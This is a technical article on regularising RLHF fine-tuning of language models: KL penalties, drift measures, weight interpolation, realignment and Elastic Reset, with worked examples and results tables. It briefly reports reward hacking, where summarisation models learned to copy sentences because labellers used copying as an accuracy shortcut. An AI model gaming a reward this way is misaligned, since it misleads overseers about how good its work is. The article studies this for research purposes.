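# Keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its initial weights: resets and interpolation as alternatives to the KL penalty

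## Drift in language-model fine-tuning, the KL penalty and the terms used here

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict human text. They then train it to be a useful assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring function grades them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The scoring function covers only part of what people want from an answer, so a model trained heavily to maximise the score tends to lose fluency, variety or earlier skills. Most developers counter this with the KL penalty, an amount subtracted from the score that grows as the model's output probabilities move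 away from those of the starting model. Other methods act on the weights instead, either by returning them to an earlier or averaged state during training or by mixing the finished model's weights with the starting ones.

### The training pipeline and the initial model

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on OpenAI's GPT-3, a model pretrained to predict the next token of web text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network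 that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. In the last stage, they trained the supervised model to score higher on the reward model, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update) with 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

The initial model is the model that enters the last stage. It has weights θ0 and policy π0(y|x), the probability it gives to each answer y for a prompt x. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to θ and the policy to π.

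The initial model can stand in for human writing because it was pretrained to predict what people write. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that a person wrote next. This loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the text, so a perfectly pretrained model would give each continuation a probability equal to how often people write it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) includes a check on this. Pretrained models had about the same average −log p on human text as on their own output, whereas instruction-tuned models had a markedly higher average on human text.

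Supervised fine-tuning weakens the link because it minimises the same kind of loss on a new set of texts, which pulls the model towards whoever wrote them. In 2022 the writers were a few dozen contractors. Now the writer is often another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for instruction data. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, started their experiments from a model whose 10,000 supervised examples all came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

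Comparisons of finished models support this. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) counted verbatim overlap with a large human corpus. In every domain, human continuations had the most overlap, pretrained models less and aligned models the least. In the English part of *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a purely pretrained version of LLaMA 3.1 ranked best overall. Both studies compare pretrained models with fully trained assistants, so they cannot show how much of the shift comes from the supervised stage and how much from reinforcement learning. Machine-written data is probably not the whole cause. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used only human-written responses and human preferences, and optimising for the preferences still covered less of human behaviour than weighting the same responses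 equally. Staying close to π0 therefore means staying close to a model that already writes differently from people.

### Drift, reward hacking and the alignment tax

Researchers often use these three terms for one phenomenon, as Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) do in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, but it helps to distinguish them.

Drift is any difference in behaviour between the fine-tuned model and the initial model. Early chat models often used phrases such as "Certainly!", which Lambert lists among the common signs of too much optimisation. Fine-tuning is meant to cause some drift, since a model with none has learnt nothing from the reward.

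Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that the people who designed the reward did not want. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 models to summarise articles, using 60,000 human comparisons. The models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The researchers had told labellers to mark down inaccuracy and had said nothing about copying. Some labellers apparently used copying as a quick test of accuracy, and the models may have exploited this.

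The alignment tax is the loss of general ability that comes with training for human preferences. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO to answer technical questions from StackExchange, its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. Ouyang and colleagues had seen similar losses in reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French–English translation. They reversed much of the loss by mixing in updates that raise the probability of pretraining text, which requires the pretraining data and the computing power to keep training on it.

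### The KL-penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues took over from earlier work on dialogue and music a reward with a built-in cost for drift:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty and log is the natural logarithm.

A reward model might score a three-token answer at 2.0. If the model in training gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is π = 0.36. If the initial model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05, the product is π0 = 0.012. The ratio π/π0 is 30, and its natural logarithm is 3.40. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.40 = 0.34, so the training algorithm receives R = 1.66. A plainer answer that scores 1.8 and has probability 0.12 under both models has a log-ratio of zero, so it has no penalty and its reward of 1.8 is higher than the first answer's. With β = 0.02, the value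 in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the first answer's penalty falls to 0.07 and its reward rises to 1.93, which is higher than the plainer answer's.

In practice, the algorithm applies the penalty at each token but adds the reward model's score only at the end of the answer. The three tokens above contribute 0.41, 0.69 and 2.30 to the log-ratio, so the algorithm can assign most of the penalty to the third.

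Averaged over answers that the trained model itself writes, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from which the penalty takes its name:

KL(π‖π0) = E<sub>y∼π</sub>[log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)]

The true average cannot fall below zero, but a single sampled answer can give a negative value. This happens when the trained model assigns its own answer a lower probability than the initial model does, and the penalty then adds to the reward. The AlpacaFarm training library, which Sun and colleagues built on, sets negative values to zero, which makes the estimate less noisy but biased.

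The policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact form, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The initial model's probabilities stay in place and the reward tilts them. In the worked example the initial odds of the first answer against the plainer one are 1 to 10 and the scores differ by 0.2. At β = 0.1 the tilt multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and the plainer answer remains the likelier. At β = 0.02 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and almost nothing is left of the initial preference. An answer that the initial model gives no probability at all keeps none, however high its reward.

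Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages varied output. It keeps the policy's text similar to the initial model's text, on which the reward model was trained, so that the reward model's scores remain meaningful. In their style tasks, where labellers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, and they expected nonsense without it. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this form of regularisation as of 2026.

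### Three measures of drift

The KL divergence above is also the most common measure of drift. It takes almost no extra computation, because training with a penalty already computes the log-ratios, but it is easy to misread. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that policies with the same KL can differ radically in quality, and that a finite sample gives a poor estimate of KL because the space of possible texts is so large. In the paper's experiments, response length varied widely, but the estimated KL did not reflect this.

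Perplexity on human text is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the trained model gives each token in text that people wrote. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A rise over the initial model's perplexity counts as drift.

These two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Suppose people complete "The film was" with "good" half the time and "dull" the other half, and two training runs start from the same initial model. One produces model G, which has nearly stopped writing "dull". The other produces model S, which has started writing "sublime".

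| | People | Initial model | Model G | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "good" | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.998 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "dull" | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "sublime" | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| KL to the initial model | | 0 | 0.68 | 2.76 |
| Perplexity on human text | | 2.0 | 31.7 | 4.0 |

Model S has drifted four times as far as model G by KL, but model G is far worse by perplexity. KL averages over what the trained model writes, and model G hardly ever writes "dull", so the loss of that word barely enters the sum. Perplexity averages over what people write, and half of that is "dull". Half of model S's output is the new word "sublime", which dominates its KL. No human text contains "sublime", so model S's perplexity rises only because the other two words have become less likely. If model G's probability for "dull" fell to one in a million, its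 perplexity would reach about 1,000 but its KL would stay at 0.69. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages strange new text but only weakly discourages the loss of variety.

The third measure is benchmark loss, the fall in score on tasks that the reward did not cover. It comes closest to what users care about, but it depends on which tasks one picks. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a drop of about 12.3 percentage points on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, alongside a gain in preference. Benchmark loss can be large even when perplexity changes little. For the StackExchange model whose HumanEval score fell by more than a quarter, perplexity rose only 4%, from 4.43 to 4.62.

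Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that suggest a KL measure can predict forgetting. The loss on earlier tasks correlated strongly with KL (R² = 0.96), even though they measured KL only on prompts from the new task. However, they used KL(π0‖π), which averages over the initial model's answers. In the film example, it would flag model G, as perplexity does.

### The reward–drift frontier

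More drift usually buys more reward, so reward alone is a poor measure of a method. The reward–drift frontier is the curve of the highest reward that a method reaches at each level of drift. Ziegler and colleagues plotted an early version for a sentiment task in which they knew the true reward, so they could compute the best attainable curve and compare PPO's results with it. They also noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which makes comparison at equal β unreliable. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL.

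Final scores have a similar weakness. These models never fully converge, as Noukhovitch and colleagues observe, and researchers stop training before the drift becomes catastrophic, so the ranking of two methods can depend on an arbitrary stopping point. A better method gets more reward at the same drift, while stopping earlier only selects another point on the same frontier of reward against drift. The same researchers concede that the reward on this frontier usually comes from the reward model that training optimised, so reward gained by exploiting that model's errors counts in full.

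### Where an anchor can act

An anchor is the model that training is meant to stay close to. In the KL-penalised reward the anchor is π0, and it acts through the objective. It can also move. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, replace π0 in the penalty with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights in training. The average θ̄ starts at θ0 and changes after every step:

θ̄ ← d·θ̄ + (1 − d)·θ

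With a decay d of 0.99, it keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the current weights, so the weights of 100 steps ago count about 37% as much as today's. The average trails behind the model, and the hold of the initial weights fades as training goes on. (Notation varies: Noukhovitch and colleagues write η for d, and Ramé and colleagues write μ for 1 − d.)

An anchor can instead act on the weights during training. Elastic Reset periodically replaces the model being trained with a moving average of its own weights. This needs no term in the reward, and the average can be kept in CPU memory, whereas a KL penalty keeps a second model on the GPU and runs it on every answer. Researchers disagree about whether the extra memory and computation give a better trade-off between reward and drift or only slow training.

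The remaining possibility is to wait until training has finished. Subtracting the initial weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the task vector, δ = θ − θ0, and weight interpolation adds back a fraction η of it:

θ(η) = θ0 + ηδ

If a weight was 0.20 in the initial model and 0.28 after fine-tuning, its entry in δ is 0.08, and η = 0.5 sets the weight to 0.24. Setting η = 0 gives the initial model, and η = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Interpolating takes no further training, so a single fine-tuning run yields a range of models to choose from.

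The parameter distance from the initial model, usually the Euclidean length of the difference in weights, shrinks in proportion to η. Behavioural distance, the difference between the two models' output distributions, need not, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. The formula does not guarantee that the model at η = 0.5 can write a grammatical sentence.

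## Why interpolated weights give a working model with less drift

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one. One reason is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden units (internal values used to compute the output), the first of which responds to plurals and the second to negation. Swapping the units, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change the network's behaviour. But averaging the original with the swapped copy gives two identical units that each respond to a blend of plurals and negation, so the network can no longer tell them apart. A fine-tuned model and its initial model usually avoid this problem because fine-tuning starts from the initial weights, so their units still line up.

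### Linear mode connectivity

Two networks are linearly mode connected if every model on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as the two at the ends. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured this with an error barrier, the highest error anywhere on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints. They treated barriers below 2% as zero.

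They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random ordering and augmentation of the data. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two final sets of weights. With k = 0, the copies shared only their random initial weights, and the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest, where it rose by less than a percentage point. The rise disappeared when the copies shared enough training before separating. ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, needed 2,000 shared steps, or 3% of its training. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, needed 20%.

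Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two of the networks, giving the copies a full-length training run after every split. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so they depend much more on the state of the network at the split than on the amount of training afterwards. A language model that enters reinforcement learning has already finished pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so by analogy it is well past the critical point.

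The analogy is loose, because those copies kept training for the same objective, whereas reinforcement learning changes it. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), networks learned one image task and then continued from those weights, either on a second task alone or on both together. The validation loss stayed low along the straight line to the weights trained on both tasks. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint have much stronger linear connectivity than models trained independently. It attributes this to the small weight changes, which keep the models in one basin, a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on this property to interpolate between the Instruct and Thinking versions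 of a language model.

Fine-tuning can also break the connection. In one set of experiments in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), the training data contained a cue to the correct label. With small and medium learning rates, there was no barrier on the line between the fine-tuned and pretrained models on data with the cue. A large learning rate, or a cue that predicted the label perfectly, produced a barrier. In those cases, the fine-tuned models also reacted differently from the pretrained ones when the researchers altered the cue.

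A fine-tuned model can be interpolated with its initial weights directly, but independently trained models must first be aligned. Without shared early training, or a procedure that matches up the models' units, there is often a severe barrier (a rise in loss) at the midpoint, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have other symmetries besides the reordering of units, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these to reduce or remove the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies such matching to separately trained language models with the same architecture, and checks the result by loss and by perplexity on WikiText, a standard set of human-written articles.

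*Model Merging* (2026) notes that if the barrier is zero, the loss on the line never rises above the average of the two endpoint losses. This rules out a collapse at the midpoint, but how much reward the midpoint keeps and how far it has drifted depend on how the outputs change along the line.

### From interpolated weights to blended probabilities

For each possible next token a language model computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Ramé and colleagues assume that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the logits respond linearly, as in a first-order Taylor expansion:

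h(θ0 + ηδ) ≈ h(θ0) + η ∇h(θ0)·δ

where h stands for the logits. In support, they report that the full weight vectors of their fine-tuned models have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of one, though they acknowledge that other researchers have found limits to the approximation. This is weak support. A change that is tiny beside the whole weight vector can still be large in its effect on the outputs.

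If the assumption holds, the last term at η = 1 is the difference between the fine-tuned and the initial logits. The model at η then has logits (1 − η)h0 + ηh1, a weighted average of the two. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the probabilities of the next token are

π<sub>η</sub> ∝ π0<sup>1−η</sup> · π<sup>η</sup>

This is a geometric mixture. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the initial model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At η = 0.5 the products are √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.671 and √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.224, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. An ordinary average of the probabilities would give 0.7 and 0.3.

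The ordinary average and the geometric mixture differ much more for rare tokens. In the earlier film example, the initial model wrote "sublime" with probability 0.001 and model S wrote it with probability 0.5. An ordinary average would put "sublime" at 25%, but the geometric mixture puts it at 3%, because a token stays likely only if both models give it substantial probability. The same rule makes lost variety harder to recover. Model G had cut "dull" from 50% to 0.1%, and the mixture at η = 0.5 restores it only to 3%. Interpolation towards the initial weights therefore quickly removes strange new text but is slow to bring back words that training has suppressed. The KL penalty has the same bias because the two methods lead to the same policies.

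### The same policy as a stronger KL penalty

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is π0 · exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the fine-tuned model has reached this optimum, its geometric mixture with the initial model is

π0<sup>1−η</sup> · (π0 · exp(r/β))<sup>η</sup> = π0 · exp(ηr/β)

again up to rescaling. The right-hand side is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/η. A model trained to the optimum at β = 0.1 and mixed at η = 0.5 is the model that training at β = 0.2 would have produced, and at η = 0.3 it corresponds to β = 0.33. Values above 1 also make sense in the formula, since η = 2 corresponds to β = 0.05, a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

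Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved this identity in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and built a method on it. The method runs the initial and fine-tuned models side by side, averages their logits at each token with weights 1 − η and η (the paper uses λ for η), and samples from the result. A developer can then try many penalty strengths after a single training run.

The identity is exact for whole answers but only approximate when a model applies it token by token. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and both models choose the first token, A or B, with equal probability. After A, the models agree. After B, the initial model gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Mixing token by token at η = 0.5 leaves A at 50%, because the models agree about the first token. The whole-answer mixture multiplies the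 probabilities of complete answers, so answers that begin with B lose weight because the models disagree about the second token. Their total falls to 0.894 of what it would be if the models agreed, and A rises to 1/1.894, or 52.8%. Token-by-token mixing therefore gives too much weight to openings after which the models disagree.

Weight interpolation therefore relies on two approximations. It gives the token-by-token mixture if the logits are linear in the weights, and that mixture approximates the true optimum at β/η.

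Liu and colleagues tested the token-by-token approximation by training models from scratch at the strengths that realignment imitates. In a toy task, they rewarded T5-small for summaries with a length between 40 and 50, and the realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar length. They then trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and compared realigned with retrained models at strengths from 0.01 to 0.2. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the two sets of models had similar win rates.

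A stricter comparison measured how often each model gave the higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred from each pair. On this measure, the gap between realigned and retrained models grew with η, as expected, since values above 1 extrapolate past the fine-tuned model. In another task, turning a list of arguments into prose, large values of η made the model copy the arguments verbatim and lose coherence.

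Liu and colleagues also applied realignment to Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with direct preference optimisation at β = 0.1. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. From realignment, they predicted that the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, would stay near its peak at η = 0.5. When they retrained the model at the corresponding β of 0.2, it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original.

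On Zephyr-7b they also tried averaging weights instead of logits. This avoids the main drawback of realignment, which runs two models and so doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging weights worked but scored worse than averaging logits. The two procedures would give the same model if the logits were exactly linear in the weights, so the lower score is direct evidence that they are not.

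### The quadratic law for KL

The KL divergence to the initial model falls faster than the reward as η shrinks, at least near η = 0. Let s be the rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as the weights move from θ0 along δ, and let c be the second derivative. For small η,

log(π<sub>η</sub>/π0) ≈ ηs + ½η²c

Probabilities always sum to one, and two facts follow from this. The average of s over the initial model's answers is zero, and the average of c is minus the average of s². The KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the answers of π<sub>η</sub>, which writes each answer about 1 + ηs times as often as π0 does. The first term therefore contributes η² times the average of s², and the second takes half of it away:

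KL(π<sub>η</sub>‖π0) ≈ ½η² E[s²] = ½η² δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the initial model. It measures how strongly, on average, the log-probabilities of answers respond to changes in the weights, and δᵀFδ is this measure for a step δ.

The expected reward has no such cancellation. If the model writes each answer 1 + ηs times as often, the average reward changes by η · E[s·r]. Halving a small η halves the gain and cuts the KL to a quarter. This scaling requires only that the outputs vary smoothly with the weights and that the direction raises reward, so it holds for a poorly trained model as well as an optimal one.

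In the two-token example, if the reward model prefers the first token, the reward gain is proportional to the increase in that token's probability. If the logits are linear, the exact values are as follows.

| η | Probability of first token | KL to initial model | Share of full KL | Share of reward gain | KL by the quadratic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.555 | 0.006 | 2% | 14% | 0.006 |
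| 0.25 | 0.634 | 0.036 | 10% | 33% | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 36% | 62% | 0.151 |
| 0.75 | 0.839 | 0.251 | 68% | 85% | 0.339 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 100% | 100% | 0.603 |

At η = 0.5 the model keeps 62% of the gain with 36% of the KL. The quadratic law alone would predict 50% of the gain with 25% of the KL. The law is accurate up to about η = 0.25 and then overstates the KL, because the fine-tuned model gives the first token a probability close to 1 and its distribution can change little further.

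If KL grows with the square of η and reward grows linearly with η, then the gain in reward grows linearly with the square root of KL. This fits the linear relationship that, according to Liu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) observed in RLHF.

Ramé and colleagues found that on Gemma 7B, Google's open-weight model, KL was convex in η but "almost linear", and reward was concave. An almost linear KL curve is still consistent with logits that change linearly with η. In the table above, the logits are exactly linear, yet KL rises by 0.120 between η = 0.5 and 0.75 and by 0.117 between 0.75 and 1. Heavy fine-tuning straightens the upper part of the curve, but logits that change nonlinearly with η could do the same, so the Gemma curve alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

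### What interpolation can and cannot gain over a KL penalty

On a plot of reward against KL, the interpolated models form a curve from the initial model to the fine-tuned one. Ramé and colleagues show that this curve lies above the straight line between the endpoints if KL is convex in η and reward is concave. This does not by itself make interpolation better than ordinary training. In the two-token example, interpolation gives 62% of the gain for 36% of the KL, whereas the straight line would give 36% of the gain. But training to the optimum with twice the penalty gives the same result, since it reaches the same probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

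The frontier of KL-penalised training always curves this way. At the optimum for strength β, a small increase in KL raises reward by β times that increase. If it raised reward by more, a policy with slightly more KL would have a higher penalised reward, so the original policy would not be optimal. As β falls, the optimum moves to higher KL and the slope of the frontier, which equals β, falls too. The frontier is therefore steepest at the initial model and flattens as KL grows, so a straight line between any two of its points lies below it.

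Ramé and colleagues' proof that the KL at η is at most η times the full KL also has a gap. It treats the interpolated model as an ordinary average of the two sets of probabilities. If the logits are linear in the weights, interpolation instead gives the geometric mixture, for which the bound can fail. If fine-tuning moves the two tokens to 0.99 and 0.01, the mixture at η = 0.5 has 61% of the full KL, above the 50% the bound allows. It also has 83% of the gain, so it still lies well above the straight line, as expected on a concave frontier.

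*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policy with the highest expected reward under a given KL limit is unique, and that it is the initial model tilted by the reward. These policies form a frontier that no method can exceed, whether it works on outputs or on weights. The paper also proves that if a policy stays within the same KL limit and its expected reward falls short of the optimum by ε, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β, in the notation used here. With β = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.01, that is at most 0.1. Two methods that both come this close to the frontier therefore produce nearly the same model and differ little on any measure.

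A training run may stop well short of the optimum, which leaves room for interpolation to do better. Any fine-tuned policy π is the exact optimum for the reward β · log(π/π0), which represents the preference the run actually instilled. Interpolation scales that reward down. If that reward differs from the intended reward r, perhaps because the training was noisy or brief, the interpolated models lie below the true frontier, but they can still lie above the run's earlier checkpoints, which had their own errors. Ramé and colleagues' interpolated models lay above the training runs that produced them.

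Interpolation can also produce a different model from the KL penalty where the logits bend. The frontier still sets the highest learned reward possible at a given KL, but the interpolated model may be better or worse on measures that neither the reward nor the KL captures, such as benchmark scores or human judgements. On Zephyr-7b, bending lowered the MT-Bench score.

Real runs probably do fall short. Yang and colleagues point to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the initial model and returns the one with the highest reward. Without training the policy, it often achieves more reward in practice than elaborate reinforcement learning does at the same KL.

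## Elastic Reset: returning to an averaged model during training

Elastic Reset interpolates the model towards its initial weights θ0 during reinforcement learning. It periodically copies a moving average of the weights into the model, then resets the average to θ0. Training continues from the averaged model. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that their method achieves higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

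Elastic Reset has precedents in two areas. Researchers who train agents to play video games and control simulated robots had found that erasing part of a network can help it learn. Others had trained pairs of networks to cooperate through messages in English and used repeated copying to keep the English intact. Aaron Courville, a researcher at Mila in Montreal, co-wrote the main paper in each area and the Elastic Reset paper.

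### Resets for agents that overfit early data

An agent in a simulated world often learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the algorithm samples many times. This reduces the need for slow interaction with the world, but the network trains on its earliest data far more often than on its latest. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) found that a network can overfit the early data so badly that it learns little from later data.

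In a deliberately extreme demonstration of this, they updated a simulated four-legged robot's network 100,000 times on 100 data points it had collected, before starting normal training. The robot still had not recovered almost a million data points later. Another experiment tested whether the problem was in the data or the network. An agent that made nine updates for each step in its environment performed poorly at the same running task. When the researchers gave its data to a newly initialised copy, the copy learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance, which showed that the original agent's weights were at fault rather than its data.

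As a remedy, they gave part or all of the network new random weights at regular intervals and kept the buffer. For SAC, which learned control tasks from numerical measurements, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps. For SPR, which learned Atari games from the screen, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. On 26 Atari games, SPR's interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of the scores) rose from 0.380 to 0.478, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. On the control tasks, SAC rose from 501 to 656, though the intervals overlapped. DrQ, which learns control from images, rose from 569 to 762. The gains were largest when the algorithm reused its data most heavily. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance.

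Performance drops after each reset. The agent took a few thousand steps to recover on a task it had already mastered, and on harder tasks it went on to surpass its earlier level. The quick recovery depended on the replay buffer, and performance suffered badly when the researchers emptied it periodically. They suggest that the buffer works as a model of the world that survives the reset, from which the new weights can quickly relearn how to act.

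This recipe cannot be used unchanged on a language model, because resetting to random weights would destroy the model's ability to write. It needs better weights to return to. PPO also trains on answers that the current model has just written and then discards them, so it has no replay buffer, and something else has to preserve what the run has learnt. Nikishin and colleagues describe an earlier method, ITER, which also had no replay buffer. It replaced the whole network and trained the new one to imitate the old one.

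The reset also has a different purpose in a language model, where it has to preserve the starting behaviour. Nikishin and colleagues wanted more reward, and it did not matter how far the agent's behaviour moved from where it began.

### Seeded iterated learning

An early remedy for language drift also relied on imitation. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) studied a sender network that describes something in words to a receiver network, which then acts on the description. Both networks start from supervised training on human language. When they are trained further only for success at the task, nothing rewards correct language, and their messages drift away from it. A question such as "is it a cat?" may become "is cat?", or a phrase may take on a new meaning that only the two networks share.

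Seeded iterated learning repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current networks, called the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for a set of training scenarios, always choosing the likeliest token.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps.
5. Train the student receiver on the task so that it adapts to the new sender.

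The student sender never trains on the task. It learns only by briefly imitating the teacher, which favours regular language over oddities the teacher has recently acquired. In a toy game with 3,125 objects, the researchers varied the length of each phase. When the teacher trained too briefly, imitation kept interrupting its progress, and when it trained too long, it drifted before the student began to copy it. Any method that resets during training faces the same trade-off in choosing how often to reset.

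Their larger experiment was a translation game. One network translates a French image caption into English, and another translates the English into German. Training rewards only the German, so drift shows up in the English. They measured both languages with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. Ordinary training raised German BLEU by 11.3 points but lowered English BLEU by 10.2. Freezing the network that wrote English prevented the loss, but German rose by only 5.3. Seeded iterated learning raised German by 12.6 and left English at its original level.

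The main comparison was with multitask training, which adds the loss on the original supervised data to the task loss. With a small weight on the supervised data, German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift, and English scored up to 1.2 points higher than with seeded iterated learning, but German scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower. No single weight matched seeded iterated learning on both languages.

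Lu and colleagues also stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. Each time, English BLEU began to fall sharply while German kept improving, so the student's good English had not made it any more resistant to drift. Elastic Reset is vulnerable to the same drift, because the model trains freely after its last reset and can lose what that reset restored.

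A later paper by the same five researchers, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reported a weakness that BLEU had missed. Seeded iterated learning gives worse likelihood on human text, meaning higher perplexity. Multitask training instead collapsed late in training, so the researchers combined the two methods to reduce both problems. The earlier paper had measured likelihood in the other direction, as the probability of the generated English under a pretrained language model, and that score had improved by 11%. A model can score well on this measure by writing only common phrases. Imitating the teacher's most likely wording probably leads the student to do this, since it never trains on the alternatives. Similarly, model G in the film example writes normal-looking sentences but has nearly lost a word that people use half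 the time.

### The algorithm

Elastic Reset skips the imitation phase and works on the weights directly. It starts with the model and the average both at θ0, and the average follows the same update rule, with decay d, as the moving anchor in WARP. But WARP uses its average only in a KL penalty, whereas Elastic Reset copies the average into the model. At a reset, two assignments follow in this order:

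θ ← θ̄

θ̄ ← θ0

Suppose a weight starts at 0.20. By the time of the reset, training has raised it to 0.28, and the average, which lags behind, is 0.24. The reset sets the weight to 0.24 and the average back to 0.20. Training then raises the weight again, perhaps to 0.30, and the average rises from 0.20 towards it. The model has to be reset before the average. If the average were set back to θ0 first, the model would be set to θ0 too and lose everything it had learnt from the reward.

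PPO also trains a value function, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. It then raises the probability of answers that earn more than predicted. Elastic Reset keeps the value function when it resets the policy. This preserves what was learnt about the reward during training, so the value function partly fills the role of the replay buffer in Nikishin and colleagues' work. After a reset, its predictions will be slightly out of date because they describe a policy that was scoring higher, and the averaged model's answers will tend to earn less than predicted until the value function adjusts.

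### Three experiments

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested Elastic Reset on the French–English–German translation game, on GPT-2 and on LLaMA-7B. Each test used one measure of what training was meant to improve and another of drift.

| Experiment | Method | Training goal | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation game | | German BLEU | English BLEU |
| | Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| | KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
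| | Multitask training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
| | Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 |
| | PPO | 0.596 | 33.45 |
| LLaMA-7B, StackExchange | | Reward gain | HumanEval, first attempt |
| | Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 11.0% |
| | PPO | 0.81 | 7.8% |

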